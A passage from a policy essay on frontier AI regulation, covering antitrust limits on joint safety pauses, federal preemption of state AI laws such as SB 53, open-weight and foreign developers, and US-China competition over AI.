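| Altman's licenses, 2023 | Yes | Doubtful; newcomers might find a license harder to get | No; OpenAI sought weaker rules in Europe and opposed SB 1047 | Partly; outsiders tested GPT-4 before release |
| Amodei's tests and power to block, June 2026 | Yes | No; similar for all large developers | Partly; the October draft was weaker | Partly; outsiders test Anthropic's models but cannot block them |
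| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Yes | No; similar for all frontier developers | Not known | Yes, though Anthropic can end the access |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, November 2026 | Yes | Only if the law exempts followers and Anthropic leads | Too early to tell | For 14 days |

Sacks's charge does not fit the state laws well. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their main duties only on large developers, and the November principles would also spare companies far from the frontier. These rules would give a startup an advantage over Anthropic, at least until it caught up. The other large companies' opposition to SB 1047 also suggests that they did not see regulation as an easy way to protect their position.

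Two parts of Anthropic's program better fit the charge of seeking laws that bind rivals. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, and the November essay endorses three bills for that purpose, according to Mowshowitz. The costs would fall on Chinese developers and on chipmakers such as Nvidia, while Anthropic would face weaker competition. The security argument for the controls is serious, but Anthropic's support for them doesn't show that it is willing to sacrifice its own interests.

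The other is the power to block or withdraw a model. It would burden companies that publish their model weights more heavily, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Some of Amodei's critics believe he wants strict rules to suppress these cheaper competitors. But the inability to recall copies also makes published models riskier, since a model that turned out to be dangerous would remain in circulation.

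Safety advocates make nearly the opposite accusation to Sacks's. They say Anthropic sought a law that was too weak to trouble it and would replace stronger state laws. The October draft is better evidence for this than anything in the record is for Sacks's claim. Under the draft, Anthropic would have chosen and paid its own evaluators, Commerce would have had to win in court before stopping one of its models, and states would have lost much of their power to do more. The company has since disowned the broad override of state law, and the November principles would replace self-certified evaluators with licensed ones. Anthropic has not yet given Congress a bill containing either change.

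Lawmakers could remove much of the suspicion without deciding what Amodei's motives are. New York already makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them. If Congress charged frontier developers a similar fee and had an agency assign the evaluators, the companies would still pay for the evaluations, but none of them could choose a lenient evaluator.

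## Competition law, preemption and foreign developers

When Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September 2026, he asked the US government for rules and for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver would be from competition (antitrust) law, which stops rivals from agreeing to compete less. Six days after his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the executives who publicly endorsed the essay on the day it was published made an illegal deal, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

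The suit may well fail, because US courts do not infer an agreement from similar public statements alone and the endorsements were vague. But it challenges one form a mutual pledge can take, an agreement among rivals to slow down together. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

### Agreements to wait and agreements to test

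Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could be as well, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

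The risk depends on how a scheme is designed. Felstead discusses one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. That developer notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

| Version of the scheme | What a rival can rely on | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Very little | Low, because there is no agreement |
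| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | The auditor's contracts | Easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The developers sign a formal agreement to pause | A firm promise | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement in court.

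Developers may not be able to defend a pledge against an antitrust claim by arguing that it promotes safety. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and in 1978 the Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the worst risks fall on people who never bought anything from them, but a company's lawyers can hardly count on that.

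Rivals also take a legal risk if they punish a defector themselves. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs, and ran its own tribunals to decide who had broken its rules. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal in 1941 and called the guild an "extra-governmental agency". AI developers could face the same objection if they jointly refused to work with an unsafe rival, as in one of Han and colleagues' models.

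Courts are more lenient toward common safety standards, which they normally judge under the rule of reason. A shared test can help customers compare products, and companies remain free to compete on everything else. The leniency has limits. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give antitrust immunity to makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit.

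The wording of a pledge therefore matters. "Each of us will test every model for these dangers before release" is a standard, even if the tests take six weeks, while "None of us will release a model before 1 March" restricts output. Companies should also avoid agreeing on a maximum level of safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

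### What an unlawful pledge could cost

Suppose 20 million subscribers prove that a joint slowdown reduced the value of their service by $1 a month for a year. Their combined loss would be $240 million. US law triples antitrust damages and can make any one participant pay the whole sum, so a single developer could owe $720 million, which is 720 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

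In the two-developer example, each company gained 2 points, or $200 million, when both kept the pledge instead of breaking it. If each company had more than a 28 percent chance of paying that $720 million, the expected cost would exceed the gain, and neither should sign.

Developers may already be limiting joint safety work because of antitrust concerns. International Center for Law & Economics comments to the antitrust agencies discuss a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models already on the market, and a suggestion that these concerns may discourage such work on unreleased models. Antitrust may not have been the only reason, since companies also guard unreleased models from competitors for commercial reasons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already warned that even beneficial cooperation among AI labs could raise antitrust issues, but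 said that such cooperation could help consumers if the companies had the right procedures in place.

### When government direction protects an agreement

Governments can require coordination that would be illegal if companies arranged it privately. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up. The Sherman Act would have barred growers from setting up the program themselves, but the Court held that the Act did not apply to acts of a state.

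A state cannot simply give private companies permission to collude, however. Under the test from the *Midcal* case of 1980, their conduct has to meet two conditions:

- the state has clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition in that area;
- the state actively supervises what the companies do.

*Midcal* concerned a California law that made wine dealers follow prices set by producers. The state's policy was clear enough, but no official reviewed the prices, so the arrangement did not qualify for immunity from federal antitrust law.

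SB 53 would probably fail both conditions if developers used it to defend a joint delay. It does not require rivals to agree on anything, and no official approves their frameworks. A statute that required every developer to test for six weeks would avoid the problem because, as Felstead notes, companies that obey a binding legal duty are not conspiring.

A request from federal officials offers much less protection from antitrust liability than a statute. When oil companies were prosecuted for jointly buying up surplus gasoline, they argued that the government had known about the program. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that they would not gain immunity even if officials had "winked at" the program. President Trump's signature on the September accord does not exempt its signatories either. The accord's provisions on audits and internal controls carry little antitrust risk, but the meetings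 it provides for would become riskier if participants discussed release dates.

Even a formal waiver from a federal agency would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, but Congress could bind them by statute. It has already done so for some defense purposes through the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Officials have used the act to increase supplies in emergencies, but it is doubtful that they could use it to slow an industry.

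Joint lobbying has stronger protection under antitrust law. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, competitors may campaign together for a law even if they want it to hurt other companies. The railroads in *Noerr* had run a publicity campaign against truckers. AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to require a 90-day wait, but they take a legal risk if they agree among themselves to observe one before Congress acts.

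A hostile administration can exploit that antitrust risk. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the first Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it months later without bringing a case. An AI pledge that a state encouraged and the White House disliked could prompt a similar investigation.

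### The requests for an exemption in 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines for collaboration between competitors in 2024 and advised companies to review the statutes and case law, as the American Action Forum recounts. In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to create safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months.

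After Amodei's September essay, the discussion moved from guidance to exemptions. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

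Critics of corporate power were just as skeptical. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gathered the views of antitrust experts in November. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but the most common response was that agency guidance would help. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

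Altman thought companies could start reassuring one another without waiting for an exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, agrees that the debate has understated what they can already do (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). They can probably share information about dangerous flaws, develop common tests and give outside evaluators access, but joint delay is the difficult case.

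Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, because companies could use it to discuss prices and products while claiming to discuss safety. But an honest company that wanted a joint delay to last might also ask for permission and enforcement, because companies need permission to make the pledge and enforcement to trust that others will keep it. Congress could meet both needs with one rule that specified the delay, so that nobody had to trust the companies with a private agreement.

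### The campaign against state AI laws

Such a rule would have to last, but the American rules on safety frameworks are state laws that the federal government has been trying to remove. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directed several agencies to act against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to sue over such laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones and make the states that had them ineligible for certain broadband funds.

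The order cannot cancel a state law. State laws remain in effect until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Congress has overridden state laws in other industries, for example by barring states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, as the law firm Baker Botts notes.

In January the attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up a team to challenge state laws. Andy Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), found that this was the only one of the order's March deadlines the administration met. By late June the Commerce Department had still not published its list.

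The administration's main success came in Colorado, whose law against algorithmic discrimination was the only one the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to suspend enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had repealed the law by July. Jung credits the task force, though the law firm Jenner & Block notes that the department's announcement did not mention it. In August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

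The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53 or New York over the RAISE Act by early December. Its arguments against Colorado's law would not transfer easily. The department objected that the law could force models to produce false results and that it exempted discrimination that promoted diversity, but SB 53 does neither.

The task force could argue instead that a state is regulating interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that applied to pork from other states, because the law treated local and out-of-state farmers alike. SB 53 also treats developers the same wherever they are based. A free-speech challenge might do better, because the state compels companies to publish their views on risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies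 report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

New York has created an AI enforcement unit despite the threat. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy.

### Federal floors and ceilings

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. A federal floor lets states require more, while a ceiling does not.

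Suppose a state requires six weeks of outside testing before release. Developer A tests willingly because it knows its rival, B, must do the same. Congress then passes its own rule. The table shows what testing the law would then require of both companies in that state.

| Federal testing requirement | As a floor | As a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks | 0 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
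| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

A two-week floor changes nothing for A, but a two-week ceiling lets B release its model four weeks before A does. A may still want to test for six weeks, but the last four are a voluntary promise again, and A has the same reason to break it as before the state acted. A strict ceiling would serve A better than the state law did, because it would require eight weeks of testing nationwide.

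In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, released a draft bill that offered more in exchange for limiting state laws. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still have regulated how people use and distribute AI. A commission of House Democrats said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

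Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members to want strict AI rules but points out that their bills have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A Democratic Congress is also unlikely to give Trump a law that preempts state rules without imposing federal duties. That leaves either a compromise that combines real federal duties with some preemption, or no law. Smith (2026), in the *Lawfare* article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

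State laws therefore look safer than they did a year ago, but developers have to plan further ahead than the two years a Congress lasts. Suppose A is 80 percent confident that B will comply while a law is in force, and 20 percent confident if it is repealed. In the assurance game, A keeps its pledge only if its confidence is above 50 percent. If the law has a one-in-five chance of repeal each year, A is 51 percent confident that B will be complying in three years, and 45 percent confident that it will be in four. The law thus gives more support to a testing schedule for next spring's model than to a security program that takes four years to build, which is the kind of safeguard Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not manage alone.

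### Foreign developers and open models

As written, none of the three main laws is limited to local companies. SB 53 does not require a developer to be based in California, and New York's act requires only a partial connection to the state. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and usually requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU.

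A penalty is hard to collect from a developer with no customers, offices or bank accounts in the jurisdiction that imposed it. A developer that operates only in China can ignore a fine from California, because courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. The EU can threaten to shut a company out of a market of about 450 million people, but this deters only companies that want to sell there.

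Open-weight models are harder to regulate because anyone can download and run them without the developer's help. The AI Act exempts many of these models from some duties, but not models that pose a systemic risk. A government can still order a local website to remove the files, or regulate local companies that run the model as a service, but it can do little about copies on private computers or foreign websites.

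A capable model can also fall below the laws' computing thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a third of the European threshold and about 3 percent of the American ones. Newer models tend to use more computing power, but efficient training will keep some capable models below any fixed threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, while SB 53's threshold stays at 10^26 until California's legislature changes it.

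### Governments in the same race

If the United States made all its developers keep a pledge, they would no longer have to worry about one another breaking it, but they would still have to worry about a developer in China. The two governments would then be in the same position as companies A and B, except that no court or police force has the authority to punish either one for a breach.

A government may also enforce rules less strictly at home because it wants its own companies to win. It benefits from their taxes, exports and military uses. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Huamani says the Trump administration has been vocal about wanting American labs to outpace Chinese competitors. In September Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A developer deciding whether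 to trust the backstop has to judge whether officials would block an American model while a Chinese one was catching up.

States have sometimes restrained one another without a higher authority. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons program after signing. AI training may be easier to monitor than biological weapons research, because large data centers use a lot of electricity and specialized chips. But inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, and governments would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors look.

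The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the written statements after the talks included no such agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November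 2026).

If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation through the incident channel might prevent retaliation. The channel would do less to support a safety pledge, because it is for reporting accidents, not for proving that a developer ran its tests. Public accounts of the talks describe no common safety standard, inspections or penalties.

### Whether regulation at home hands the lead abroad

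Opponents of regulation argue that a careful country will fall behind a careless one. Altman used this argument in 2025 against requiring government approval before release. If American rules slowed American developers and a Chinese developer built the most dangerous systems first, the rules would have reduced American influence without reducing the danger.

How much a rule would hurt American developers in competition with Chinese ones depends on the size of the American lead and on what the rule delays. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The best Chinese models were still some months behind late in the year. If the gap is seven months, or about 210 days, and both countries otherwise advance at the same speed, six weeks of testing before each American release would cut the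 gap in public models to about 170 days. The gap would not shrink further with each generation, because developers can work on the next model while outsiders test the current one.

A wait before using a new model for research is different, because the lost work adds up. In the earlier example, a developer that waited 90 days lost 18 days of work per generation if the new model made research 20 percent faster, and 90 days if it doubled the speed. A 210-day lead would last through eleven such waits in the first case and two in the second. The objection is therefore weak against release testing and much stronger against a long wait once AI does most of the research.

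Supporters of regulation reply that the United States can also slow China. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which leaves Chinese developers with less computing power. If the controls slow Chinese developers more than safety rules slow American ones, American companies can take precautions without losing their lead. But some restricted chips still reach China. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The same month Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share. Those sales would give up part of the American lead for revenue, which weakens any argument by the government that it cannot spare six weeks for testing.

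Export controls may also make a later agreement harder. China could see them as an attempt to win the race and doubt any American offer to slow down together. The controls could instead give China a reason to negotiate if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for inspections. People outside the talks can't easily judge which effect is stronger.

Good security is a better reply to foreign competition, because a lead disappears if someone steals the model. A law requiring every American developer to protect its weights against foreign spies would slow those developers somewhat but help preserve their lead. China also regulates AI, and since 2023 has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. Its rules focus heavily on political content, though, and passing does little to show that a model is safe in other respects.

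Congress could also include an exception for foreign competition in the law. A statute might require 90-day waits but let an agency shorten them for everyone if it found that a foreign developer was within, say, two months of the frontier. Unlike the exceptions for careless rivals in companies' own policies, this would be a single public decision, so at least no American developer would gain an advantage over another. But American developers would have a strong incentive to persuade the agency that Chinese developers were close to the frontier.
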